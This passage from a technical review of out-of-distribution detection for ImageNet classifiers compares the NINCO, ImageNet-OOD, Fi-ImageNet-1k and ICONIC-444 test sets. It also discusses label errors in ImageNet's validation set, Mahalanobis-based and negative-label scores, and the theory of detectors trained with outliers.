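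Class selection deals with categorical contamination, but incidental contamination can survive it. More than fifty of the 637 classes are cooked dishes, such as *omelet*, *enchilada* and *fish and chips*. People usually photograph these on a plate, which is an ImageNet-1K class, and Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images like this from NINCO. The published class list also includes nine occupations, among them *nurse*, *astronaut* and *beekeeper*, although the second step should have removed them because WordNet puts people under *organism*. Photographs of beekeepers are a particular worry because they often show hives, and *apiary* is an ImageNet-1K class. A count on 400 random images, like the one for the older sets, would show how common this contamination is.

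### OOD images in ImageNet's own validation set

The ID side of the benchmark contains errors, although both constructions rely on it being correct. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled all 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes, with suggestions from image models on screen. By the new labels, called ReImageNet, about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label, and 3.8% show no ImageNet-1K class.

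Most of the wrong labels don't affect the evaluation of OOD detection. For example, one photograph labeled *Saharan horned viper* shows a sidewinder, but both snakes are ImageNet-1K classes, so the image is ID under either label. The harmful images are those with no ImageNet-1K object, because the evaluation counts them as ID and penalizes a detector for rejecting them.

Rozumnyi and colleagues, from the same research group in Prague, made a test set out of these images in September 2026. They started with 2,597 images that the ReImageNet annotators had left without a class, 474 of them marked "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 marked "uncertain". (Volkov and colleagues count only 1,886 images without a class. Their verification was still under way, so the two papers probably used different versions of the labels.)

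For each image, the new annotators had five kinds of evidence:

- a description by GPT-5.4, which could name an ImageNet-1K class or anything else
- the results of a reverse image search, which sometimes found the original photograph and its caption
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet-1K classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image
- the classes to which ReImageNet annotators had often moved images with the same original label

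One of the images shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet labels *electric ray*. Before accepting it as out-of-distribution, the annotators had to make two checks that catch different mistakes. They had to rule out the classes that look similar to a model and the classes that people tend to confuse with electric rays.

Two annotators independently labeled each image OOD, ID or ambiguous. They could label an image OOD only if no ImageNet-1K object was visible anywhere in it and they could name what it did show. If they agreed, their label was final. If not, a third annotator joined them, and the image was labeled ambiguous unless all three agreed on another label.

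| Mark in ReImageNet | Images | OOD | ID | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1K class | 474 | 205 (43.2%) | 197 (41.6%) | 72 (15.2%) |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 (21.2%) | 765 (36.0%) | 908 (42.8%) |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 (25.2%) | 962 (37.0%) | 980 (37.7%) |

The 655 OOD images became Fi-ImageNet-1k. They show 522 different things, and 358 of the images show a close relative of the original label's class, such as another breed or another species of the same genus.

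Trained annotators had decided that 474 images showed no ImageNet-1K class, but the second team found one in 197 of them. Different rules probably explain part of the disagreement. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every visible object, but dropped this rule because the labels then depended on how hard each person looked for things a few dozen pixels wide. They settled on objects that stand out at first viewing. The second team looked for an ImageNet-1K object anywhere in the image, which is the rule NINCO uses.

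The 655 images also affect every FPR measured against the full validation set. Researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the 50,000 images and rejects 2,500. A perfect detector would reject the 655 OOD images first, leaving 1,845 rejections for the other 49,345 images, so it would accept 96.3% of those instead of 95%. Its threshold would be looser than intended, which could raise its FPR on any OOD test set. A detector that can't tell the 655 images from the rest would still accept about 95% of the others. Errors in the ID set therefore put better detectors at a disadvantage, as contamination of the OOD test sets does.

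The distortion is small for now but would grow as detectors improve. The best detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested reject only about 230 of the 655 OOD images and accept about 95.4% of the rest of the ID set. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoid the distortion by dropping the 655 OOD images and the 980 ambiguous ones from their ID set, which leaves 48,365 images.

Volkov and colleagues did not check the training images. If they had the same share of OOD images as the validation set, about 17,000 of the 1.28 million training photographs would show no ImageNet-1K class, and the classifier would have learned to label them confidently anyway. The two sets are known to differ, so this is only a rough guess.

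They also estimated label errors in datasets derived from ImageNet-1K. They took the images on which two quite different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer differed from the label. It differed for 4.7% of these images in the relabeled validation set and 13.4% in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same 1,000 classes. They attribute the difference to at least 2,861 wrong labels among 50,889 drawings. This is a lower bound only if the models are no worse at drawings than at photographs, which is doubtful because every model they tested did worse on toys, drawings and other renditions. Some of the "errors" may be the models' mistakes. ImageNet-Sketch matters here because researchers use it as an example of covariate shift when they study what detectors respond to.

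### What each design risks

| | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,879 | 31,807 | 655 |
| Classes | 64 | 637 | 522 |
| Average images per class | 92 | 50 | 1.3 |
| Source of images | mostly outside ImageNet | ImageNet-21K | ImageNet-1K validation set |
| Largest possible standard error of the FPR | 0.7 points | 0.3 points | 2.0 points |

NINCO is the most exposed to the problem of OOD images coming from a different source than the ID images. Fi-ImageNet-1k is the least exposed, since its images were collected and checked in exactly the same way as the ID images. Rozumnyi and colleagues also raise this objection against ImageNet-OOD, because its images come from outside ImageNet-1K, but it seems much weaker there, since the two datasets share a collection procedure.

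**Overlap with pretraining data.** Many modern classifiers train on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K. *ICONIC-444* points out that such a model may already have been trained on images like those in ImageNet-OOD, which could inflate its results. It may even have been trained on the same images with their correct ImageNet-21K labels, in which case it would have learned to tell the "unknown" classes apart from the known ones. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, but others who use the set have to watch for it.

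NINCO shares mostly classes with ImageNet-21K, since only one of its 64 classes takes its images from there. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether pretrained models had a larger advantage on the NINCO classes that also exist in ImageNet-21K, and found no substantial difference. This is reassuring about shared classes, but it doesn't show what happens when the images are shared too. Fi-ImageNet-1k may have a milder version of the problem. A reverse image search can find some of its photographs online, so models trained on images from the web may have seen them with a caption.

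Fi-ImageNet-1k has few images, but a standard error of 2 points is small enough to see large differences between detectors. To test this, Rozumnyi and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other test sets. For every set and classifier, the average FPR over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the FPR on the full set. But detectors that differ by only a point or two will be hard to rank, and 1.3 images per class are too few to identify which classes a detector fails on, which NINCO was designed to show.

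The precision of NINCO's mean FPR depends more on the number of classes than on the number of images. Bitterwolf and colleagues report the mean of the 64 class FPRs, which for their best detector range from 0% to 98%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. If we treat the 64 classes as a sample from all the classes they could have chosen, the standard error of the mean is 29/√64, or nearly 4 points. That is five or six times the error in the table, which is calculated as if the classes were fixed. Comparisons between detectors on the same 64 classes are more precise, because a class that is hard for one detector tends to be hard for others.

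These sets were selected for difficulty, so none of them resembles what a deployed classifier would typically receive. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for hard classes, Yang and colleagues picked sister classes of ImageNet-1K classes, and every image in Fi-ImageNet-1k once fooled the people who checked ImageNet's labels. An FPR of 65% on Fi-ImageNet-1k therefore estimates how often a detector accepts look-alikes, not how often a real system would accept unfamiliar inputs in general.

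The selection in Fi-ImageNet-1k relied on human mistakes, whereas ImageNet-O kept the images on which one particular ResNet-50 was confident. But Fi-ImageNet-1k also depended on a model, because it included an image only if the annotators could name what it showed, and GPT-5.4's description was part of their evidence. Images that GPT-5.4 could not identify were presumably more likely to be classed as ambiguous. Rozumnyi and colleagues evaluate one family of detectors that uses lists of possible OOD classes written by GPT-5.4, so these detectors may have a slight advantage on this set.

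All three sets depend on a few people deciding what counts as an ImageNet-1K object, and the table of verdicts shows how often careful people disagree. Volkov and colleagues report that when GPT-4o disagreed with their annotators on a set of difficult images, the annotators fully or partly accepted its answer in about half the cases. Fi-ImageNet-1k is best protected against such errors because each image received two independent verdicts. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe inspecting each NINCO image once, though they researched the difficult cases.

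Excluding unclear images is also a judgement. It makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it removed 980 candidates from Fi-ImageNet-1k, more than were kept. A deployed system would have to handle such images, and none of the three sets measures how well it would do so.

### Leaving ImageNet

*ICONIC-444*, published in January 2026 by a team from Graz University of Technology and the company KESTRELEYE, argues for building a new dataset designed for OOD detection. It objects that NINCO is small, that ImageNet-OOD overlaps with pretraining data, and that neither set lets testers control how finely the ID and OOD classes differ. For instance, a tester might want to know whether a detector that can reject a stone among almonds can also reject a different kind of almond.

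The team collected more than 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of small objects with a prototype of an industrial sorting machine. A vibrating conveyor separates the objects and feeds them onto a chute. The objects then fall past a camera, which photographs them in mid-air against an evenly lit blue background, and software crops each object out. Of the 444 classes, 387 are food, including 12 types of wheat, and 57 are other things such as glass and stones. For 53 classes the team damaged the objects on purpose, for example by drilling holes in pasta.

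This setup avoids most of the flaws in the ImageNet test sets. No ID object can be hidden in the background. The team chose classes so that each object belongs to exactly one, bought food-grade products or seeds from breeders, and handled one class at a time, cleaning the machine after each run. They also trained classifiers on one part of the data, used them to flag suspicious images in the rest, and checked those by hand.

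They then defined four tasks, each with its own ID classes:

| Task | ID classes | Near-OOD classes | Near-OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | 7 | 380 | 190,000 |
| Wheat | 12 | 375 | 187,500 |
| Kernels | 29 | 358 | 179,000 |
| Food-grade | 324 | 63 | 31,500 |

In every row, the ID and near-OOD classes add up to 387, so the near-OOD images show the foods that are not in the ID classes. Of the 57 non-food classes, 51 supply the "far" OOD images and the other six are used for tuning. Two further groups contain synthetic images and photographs from existing datasets, including ImageNet, Places and Textures. These photographs again have to be checked for ID objects, which is easy if the ID classes are 12 types of wheat grain and harder if they are 324 kinds of food.

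The main drawback is that the images are all of one kind. A detector that works well on falling grains may not work on photographs of streets or animals, so *ICONIC-444* presents the dataset as a complement to existing ones. The team also photographed one class at a time, so any small change in the lighting or camera between runs would coincide with a change of class. A classifier could learn to use such differences, and a detector could use them to identify a new class without relying on the object's appearance. Photographing some classes again in a separate run and testing on those images would show whether this happens.

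## How detectors perform on the clean test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues published the first results on NINCO in 2023. They combined eleven post-hoc scores with 26 public classifiers, measured the FPR of each resulting detector on each of NINCO's 64 classes, and reported the mean of its 64 FPRs.

Some evaluation software instead pools all the images and reports the share that the detector accepts, as do Rozumnyi and colleagues. Pooling weights each class by its size, so the two-toed amphiuma, a salamander with 176 images, counts nearly six times as much as the horse hoof clam with 31. Under the mean, every class counts for 1/64. The mean seems the better choice for NINCO, because the size of a class depends mostly on how many photographs survived the cleaning, not on how often a classifier would receive such images. In practice the two results are close. The best detector of 2023 had a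 mean FPR of 27.5%, and adding up the images it accepted in each class gives a pooled FPR of about 26.8%.

### No score worked on every classifier

These are some of the 2023 mean FPRs on NINCO, in percent. ViT-B and SwinV2-B are transformers, and the others are convolutional networks.

| Classifier | Pretraining | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Relative cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
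| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 51.9 | 37.8 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 45.0 |
| BiT-M | ImageNet-21K | 67.8 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 54.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 47.2 | 41.1 | 49.6 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 51.1 | 41.1 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 48.2 |
| ViT-B | none | 69.5 | 67.7 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 69.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 64.7 | 71.5 | 65.8 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 72.4 | 74.3 | 85.9 | 69.5 | 62.1 |

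The Mahalanobis distance gave the best result of the whole evaluation and also some of the worst. Compared with the MSP baseline, it lowered the FPR from 51.9% to 27.5% on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K but raised it from 72.4% to 85.9% on a ResNet-50. It did worse than MSP on 11 of the 26 classifiers. The maximum logit beat MSP on all nine classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but on only three of the twelve trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Testing a new score on a single network could therefore have shown a large improvement or none, depending on the network.

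The ranking of detectors also depends on the measure. By AUROC, Mahalanobis beat MSP on 22 of the 26 classifiers. On SwinV2-B its AUROC was higher (88.0% against 86.3%) although its FPR was almost 12 points worse. The FPR depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, so Mahalanobis probably ranks most images well but gives a minority of ID images very low scores.

Only two kinds of score beat MSP fairly consistently. The relative Mahalanobis score compares two distances. Let $d_c(x)$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from an image's features to the mean of class $c$, and $d_{\text{all}}(x)$ the distance to the mean of all training images, using a covariance matrix computed without regard to class. Then

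$$S_{\text{RMaha}}(x) = -\min_c \,\big(d_c(x) - d_{\text{all}}(x)\big)$$

The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever makes an image unusual for reasons unrelated to its class. This score beat MSP on 22 of the 26 classifiers.

The cosine score is the cosine of the angle between the image's features and the nearest class mean, so it ignores the length of the feature vector. The relative cosine score applies a softmax to the cosines for all 1,000 classes and takes the largest value, which measures how far the best class is ahead of the others. Each score beat MSP on 23 classifiers, but neither came close to Mahalanobis on the ViT.

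### Which classes are hard

Even the best detector, the ViT with Mahalanobis, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, 91% of the cat-faced spiders and 84% of the donuts as in-distribution. It accepted none of the gramophones, sweet peas or California pitcher plants. Many people would also mistake a fur seal for a sea lion, but few would mistake a donut for a bagel.

The fur seal photographs contain enough information to distinguish fur seals from sea lions. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave them to a ViT that classifies images into the ImageNet-21K classes, which include *fur seal*. It classified 92% of them correctly and labeled only 6% as sea lions. The ViT that fails on them as a detector was also trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet-1K, so it had probably learned the difference. Either the later training on 1,000 classes removed that difference from the features, or the Mahalanobis score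 doesn't use it.

Some failures are specific to one combination of network and score. With Mahalanobis, ConvNeXt-B accepted 92% of the long-tailed silverfish, while the ViT accepted 8%. ConvNeXt-B also accepted 87.5% of the gramophones with Mahalanobis but none with MSP. On the ViT, the maximum logit improved on MSP mainly for the easier classes and hardly helped on the hard ones. A mean over 64 classes does not show these differences, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the results for every class.

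### What pretraining contributes

Classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K were clearly ahead in 2023, partly because most of them are more accurate. With MSP, the mean FPR fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose.

Pretraining also seems to improve the features in a way that accuracy doesn't capture. When Bitterwolf and colleagues took the best of the eleven scores for each classifier, the twelve classifiers without pretraining all performed at about the same level, whatever their accuracy, and none got below 53.7%. The pretrained BiT-M is less accurate than most of those twelve, at 82.3%, but it reached 40.7% with ViM, a score that measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

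The evaluation includes seven networks both with and without ImageNet-21K pretraining. Pretraining lowered the best FPR of all seven, by an average of 17 points (range 9 to 30).

These "best" FPRs are somewhat too low, because the choice among eleven scores was based on the NINCO results themselves. A user who has to pick a score before seeing the OOD images would do worse on average. A fairer comparison would choose the score using other OOD data and then report its FPR on NINCO.

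The kind of pretraining matters at least as much as the amount. An EfficientNet-B7 also trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million images, had a best FPR of 55.7%, slightly worse than the same architecture without it (53.7%). Two ViTs pretrained with CLIP on pairs of images and captions reached 49.1% and 53.7%. Similar ViTs that were also trained on a 12,000-class subset of ImageNet-21K, after CLIP and before ImageNet-1K, had best FPRs of about 40%. This was still much higher than the FPR of the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K alone, although these models were more accurate. Zero-shot CLIP models, which compare an image with the class names without training on ImageNet, had FPRs of 67% or more.

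Pretrained networks may also have met the "unknown" classes before. Bitterwolf and colleagues' check for this, which found no substantial difference, compared the 55 NINCO classes that have counterparts in ImageNet-21K with the nine that have none. The detailed results are more mixed than that summary suggests. Averaged over the seven pairs of networks, pretraining lowered the FPR by these amounts:

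| Score | 55 classes also in ImageNet-21K | 9 classes not in ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 13.9 points | 7.1 points |
| Mahalanobis | 13.5 points | 21.2 points |

With MSP, pretraining helped more on the classes the networks had already seen, in all seven pairs. With Mahalanobis, it helped more on the new classes. If prior exposure explained the gains, pretraining should have helped more on the seen classes with both methods. But nine classes are very few when the FPR varies so much between classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that the two groups differ in difficulty. The check makes it unlikely that overlap explains most of the benefit, but it can't rule out a smaller effect.

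### Failing on a black image

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran all 17 unit tests on every combination of score and classifier and found failures that had not shown up on the photographs. Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM, three feature-based scores that can do very well on NINCO, each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. The cosine and relative cosine scores each failed several tests on only seven classifiers.

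Many of the failures were total. This table gives the FPR in percent for plain images:

| Classifier | Score | Black | White | Random grey | Random single color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21K | Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21K | ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21K | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
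| ConvNeXt-B, no pretraining | Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A system using ConvNeXt-B with Mahalanobis would accept a black frame from a covered camera and name an object in it, while the much cruder MSP score would reject the frame. ViM on a pretrained ConvNeXt-B had a mean FPR of 41.5% on NINCO, compared with 47.2% for MSP, so a researcher who tested only on photographs would have preferred ViM.

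### Mahalanobis++

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025), who helped create NINCO, trace the Mahalanobis score's erratic performance to the length, or norm, of the feature vector.

The Mahalanobis score models the features of each class as a Gaussian and assumes that all 1,000 classes have the same covariance. The norms within a class should then hardly vary, because the squared norm of a high-dimensional Gaussian vector concentrates around $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) + \|\mu\|^2$. Müller and Hein found that the norms of a SwinV2-B's training features varied far more than predicted, both within classes and between them. They also measured how much the covariance of individual classes deviated from the shared covariance matrix. The deviation was 0.26 for the SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3-B, a transformer on which Mahalanobis also does poorly, but only 0.05 for the ViT on which it works well.

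A made-up example with one feature shows how this produces errors. Suppose class A has mean 10 and standard deviation 4, and class B has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. If the classes are equally large, the shared variance is (16 + 0.25)/2, or about 8.1. An OOD image with feature value 0 lies four of B's standard deviations from B's mean, but with the shared variance its squared distance to B is only 4/8.1, or about 0.5. An image of class A that lies one standard deviation from A's mean has a squared distance to A of 16/8.1, or about 2. The detector therefore ranks the OOD image as more familiar than a typical image of class A.

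In the SwinV2-B, images with small feature norms get high scores whether they are ID or OOD, and images with large norms get low ones. Müller and Hein confirmed this by rescaling the features of OOD images, which became easier to detect when the norm was larger and harder when it was smaller. The detector accepts black and single-color images because they contain little variation, so they often cause weak activations in the network and have small norms.

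The remedy is to divide each feature vector by its norm:

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|_2}$$

The method then estimates the class means and the covariance matrix from the normalized training features and computes the Mahalanobis score as before. It needs no further training of the network and has no parameters to tune. For the SwinV2-B, normalization reduced the deviation between classes from 0.26 to 0.12. The ID images that the detector wrongly rejected came from 728 classes instead of 634. If the shared covariance matrix fitted every class equally well, they should come from nearly all 1,000 classes, so the fit is better but still far from perfect.

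Müller and Hein tested the change on 44 networks:

- On NINCO, it lowered the FPR of the Mahalanobis score by 10.9 points on average. The SwinV2-B went from 58.2% to 31.3%.
- The lowest FPR on NINCO was 18.4%, with a ConvNeXtV2-L, down from 34.6% without normalization.
- On three networks they report in detail, the number of failed unit tests fell from 5, 10 and 14 out of 17 to zero.

Normalization also helped on 41 of the 44 networks when results were averaged over five test sets, including NINCO. The exceptions were a ResNet-50 and two ViTs of the kind that had done best in 2023. The norms of those ViTs already behave roughly as a Gaussian model predicts, so normalization makes their results 2 to 3 points worse. The ViT results support the explanation, because a fix that helped every network might be working for some other reason.

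The 18.4% is the lowest value among 44 networks and 16 scores on the same test set, so it is slightly optimistic. The average improvement of 10.9 points doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing the same score with and without normalization on every network.

### Results in 2026

Rozumnyi and colleagues published the most recent comparison in September 2026. It covers 21 post-hoc scores, including the Mahalanobis score with and without normalization. The next table gives the pooled FPR in percent on the three clean sets. For each entry, they picked the score with the lowest FPR on that same test set.

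| Classifier | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4 | 64.1 | 80.2 |
| SwinV2-B | 32.0 | 36.5 | 73.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 26.3 | 35.5 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B | 24.2 | 33.5 | 69.0 |
| DINOv2-g | 29.3 | 40.7 | 68.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 17.0 | 25.7 | 67.8 |
| EVA02-L | 16.9 | 18.8 | 65.0 |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1 | 38.4 | 64.4 |

EVA02-L, a transformer with 305 million parameters, is the most accurate classifier of the eight. Its best detection score was Mahalanobis++ on NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k, while on ImageNet-OOD it was NECO, another feature-based score. The two DINO models learned their features without labels, and only their last layer was trained on ImageNet-1K.

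Much of the drop from 27.5% in 2023 to 16.9% comes from using a different network rather than better detectors. The ViT-B that reached 27.5% in 2023 reaches 24.2% in this table with the best of 21 scores. Some of that three-point drop comes from pooling the images, and some probably comes from the ID set, which Rozumnyi and colleagues had cleaned. Müller and Hein also measured EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ on NINCO, apparently against the full validation set, and got 18.6%, compared with 16.9% in the later paper. New scores have helped more on networks that used to do badly with Mahalanobis. ConvNeXt-B's best result went from 40.5% in 2023 to 26.3%, but the ResNet-50 has barely improved, from 62.1% to 59.4%.

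Fi-ImageNet-1k is much harder than the other two sets for every network. EVA02-L accepts 65.0% of the images in it, nearly four times the share it accepts in NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues extended the test to 30 classifiers, and the lowest rate was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B. Better scores also help less on this set, where Mahalanobis++ beats MSP by only 5.5 points on EVA02-L.

Choosing the best of the 21 scores on the test set has little effect on this conclusion. For EVA02-L on Fi-ImageNet-1k, seven of the scores are within two points of each other, which is about one standard error for a set of 655 images. The selection can therefore have lowered the 65.0% by only a few points, while the gap to NINCO is 48 points. Differences this small do mean that the table is not a reliable ranking of the scores.

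Pretraining on ImageNet-21K also helps less on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues included the same seven pairs of networks as the 2023 NINCO evaluation, and pretraining lowered the best FPR by an average of 4.7 points, compared with 17 points on NINCO.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard partly because most of its images show close relatives of ImageNet-1K classes, but the remaining images are also harder than NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight image-text models with a score that corresponds to relative cosine, using class names in place of class means. The models' mean FPR was 83.1% on the close relatives, 75.6% on the remaining images and 60.9% on NINCO. The remaining images are probably unusually ambiguous, since they all misled the people who checked ImageNet's labels. Detectors may also benefit on NINCO from differences in photographic style that Fi-ImageNet-1k does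 not have. The results can't separate these two explanations.

DINOv3-7B does about as well as EVA02-L on NINCO but has twice the FPR on ImageNet-OOD. EVA02-L trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD images, and DINOv3-7B did not. One would expect this pattern if exposure to the test images inflated some results, a concern raised in *ICONIC-444*. The ResNet-50 doesn't fit the pattern, because it didn't train on ImageNet-21K either, but its FPR is only about 5 points higher on ImageNet-OOD than on NINCO.

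### Comparing images with the names of unknown things

Image-text models such as CLIP allow a different kind of detector. They turn images and phrases into vectors in the same space, so a photograph of a dog lands near the words "a photo of a dog". One can classify an image by finding the closest of the 1,000 class names. The negative-label score adds a list of things that are not in ImageNet-1K and computes the share of the image's similarity to both lists that comes from the class names.

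Let $a_c$ be the cosine similarity between the image and the name of class $c$, and $b_m$ its similarity to the $m$-th negative name. The score, as Rozumnyi and colleagues give it, is

$$S_{\text{neg}}(x) = \frac{\sum_c e^{a_c/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{a_c/\tau} + \sum_m e^{b_m/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 0.01$. The small $\tau$ makes the score very sensitive to which name is closest. Take the photograph of a Denison barb that ImageNet labels *electric ray*, and suppose its similarity is 0.30 to "electric ray" and 0.32 to "Denison barb". If those are the only two names that matter, the score is $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 0.12, and the detector rejects the image. If the negative list lacks the barb and its closest entry has a similarity of 0.22, the score is above 0.999, and the detector accepts it.

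Everything therefore depends on the list. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several, and these are the mean FPRs in percent over eight image-text models:

| Negative names | Fi-ImageNet-1k | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 WordNet entries far from every ImageNet-1K class | 74.6 | 44.9 | 66.3 |
| About 19,600 names generated by GPT-5.4 | 58.6 | 50.4 | 55.5 |
| Both lists together | 58.8 | 40.7 | 53.6 |
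| The true names of the OOD objects | 13.8 | 5.3 | 17.0 |

For the generated list, GPT-5.4 wrote 20 names for each ImageNet-1K class, choosing things that people or classifiers could easily mistake for it. The prompt gives the example of *Dutch shepherd* for *German shepherd*. The last row tests whether the models could separate the images if they had the names of the unknown objects, and they mostly could. The best, SigLIP2-g, accepted only 6.0% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. The last row is not a usable detector, because nobody has those names in advance.

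Rozumnyi and colleagues attribute these detectors' limits to missing names, which are surely a large part of the cause. WordNet entries chosen to be far from every ID class are unlikely to include the Denison barb, and 20 guesses per class will miss many of the 522 things in the test set.

But the true list is also much shorter than the generated one, with 522 names instead of 19,600, so it contains far fewer wrong names. Each extra look-alike name gives an ordinary ID photograph another chance to match the negative list, and a match lowers the photograph's score and, with it, the threshold. The results show signs of this. When Rozumnyi and colleagues increased the number of generated names per class, the FPR on Fi-ImageNet-1k leveled off near 59% at 20 to 40 names, then rose to 60.9% with the full set of about 74 per class. Adding the 522 true names to the generated list would show how much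 of the 45-point gap comes from missing names and how much from superfluous ones.

The best list also depends on the OOD images. On the plants from iNaturalist, the WordNet list had an FPR of 1.2% and the generated list 40.4%, because few look-alikes of ImageNet-1K classes are wild plants. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the generated list had the lower FPR. Choosing a list therefore requires guessing what the unknown inputs will be, much as choosing training outliers does.

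Some of these choices again used the test set. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose 5,000 WordNet entries because this beat the usual 10,000 for seven of the eight models on Fi-ImageNet-1k, and they set the limit of 20 generated names per class in the same way. These differences are small compared with the gap between the lists. With generated names, SigLIP2-g reached 51.3% on Fi-ImageNet-1k, about 13 points better than any of the 30 ImageNet classifiers, although it was not trained specifically on ImageNet-1K.

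## What detectors trained with outliers estimate

The negative-label score compares an image with the names of known and unknown things. Detectors trained with outliers learn a similar comparison from photographs. Researchers have proposed several loss functions for this, each with its own score. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what a perfectly trained network would output under each loss. They found that the scores depend on at most two quantities:

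- $p(i|x)$, the probability that image $x$ came from the in-distribution and not from the training outliers
- $p(y|x,i)$, the probability of class $y$ for image $x$, given that $x$ is in-distribution

An ordinary classifier already estimates $p(y|x,i)$, so the outliers contribute only $p(i|x)$.

### When two scores make the same detector

Different formulas can define the same detector. For example, doubling every score or taking its logarithm keeps the images in the same order. Bitterwolf and colleagues call two scores $f$ and $g$ equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every possible pair of ID and OOD distributions. They prove that this holds exactly when $f = \varphi(g)$ for some strictly increasing function $\varphi$.

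The AUROC depends only on which image in each pair scores higher, and a strictly increasing function preserves every such comparison, including ties. For the converse, suppose that $f$ and $g$ disagree about whether image $x$ ranks above image $z$. If the ID distribution always produces $x$ and the OOD distribution always produces $z$, each score's AUROC is 100%, 50% or 0%, and the two AUROCs differ, so the scores aren't equivalent.

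Equivalent scores also have the same FPR. If $g$ accepts 95% of ID images at the threshold $\tau$, then $f$ accepts the same ID and OOD images at $\varphi(\tau)$.

MSP and the maximum logit are not equivalent, because only the maximum logit distinguished the two images in the three-class toy example. Two scores can have the same AUROC on a particular test set without being equivalent.

### The ideal binary discriminator

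The most direct way to use training outliers is to train a binary discriminator, a classifier that separates them from ID images. Let $q$ be its estimate of the probability that an image is ID. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log q$ for an ID image and $-\log(1-q)$ for an outlier.

Suppose a share $p(i)$ of the training images comes from the in-distribution, with density $p(x|i)$, and a share $p(o)$ comes from the outliers, with density $p(x|o)$. By Bayes' rule,

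$$p(i|x) = \frac{p(i)\,p(x|i)}{p(i)\,p(x|i) + p(o)\,p(x|o)}$$

The average loss at $x$ is then $-p(i|x)\log q - (1-p(i|x))\log(1-q)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $q = p(i|x)$. If nine out of ten occurrences of an image come from the ID data, the output that minimizes the loss is 0.9.

Cross-entropy with more than two outputs is also minimized when the output for each input is the average of that input's training targets. Any other output raises the loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the average and that output, which is zero only if they are equal. Most of the results below follow from this rule.

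We can simplify Bayes' rule by writing $r = p(x|i)/p(x|o)$ for the density ratio and $\lambda = p(o)/p(i)$ for the balance between outliers and ID images:

$$p(i|x) = \frac{r}{r+\lambda}$$

This is strictly increasing in $r$ for any positive $\lambda$, so the ideal discriminator is equivalent to the density ratio, and the balance of the training data doesn't affect its ranking. (The paper's main text misprints the denominator in this result, but the proof in its appendix has it right.)

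By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the density ratio is the best possible score for telling two known distributions apart, in the sense that no other score has a lower rate of one kind of error at any given rate of the other. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out that thresholding this ratio is therefore optimal for both FPR and AUROC. So if the OOD test images came from the same distribution as the training outliers, no detector could beat an ideal discriminator. The test images normally come from a different distribution, so a detector's success depends on how well its training outliers represent them.

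Several other methods estimate the same ratio. One fits a generative model to the ID images and a second model to a set of altered images, then takes the ratio of their densities. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) trains a network to output $\log r$ directly, using 300,000 web photographs as the outliers. Since the logarithm is strictly increasing, both methods are equivalent to $p(i|x)$ in the ideal case. The negative-label score also has this form, with an image's similarity to the class names and to the negative names in place of the two densities.

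### Why density models detect poorly

A detector could also do without outliers by fitting a generative model to the ID images and rejecting any image the model gives a low density $p(x|i)$, but this works badly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained a density model called PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and found that it typically gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 15.8%, while random scores would give 50%.

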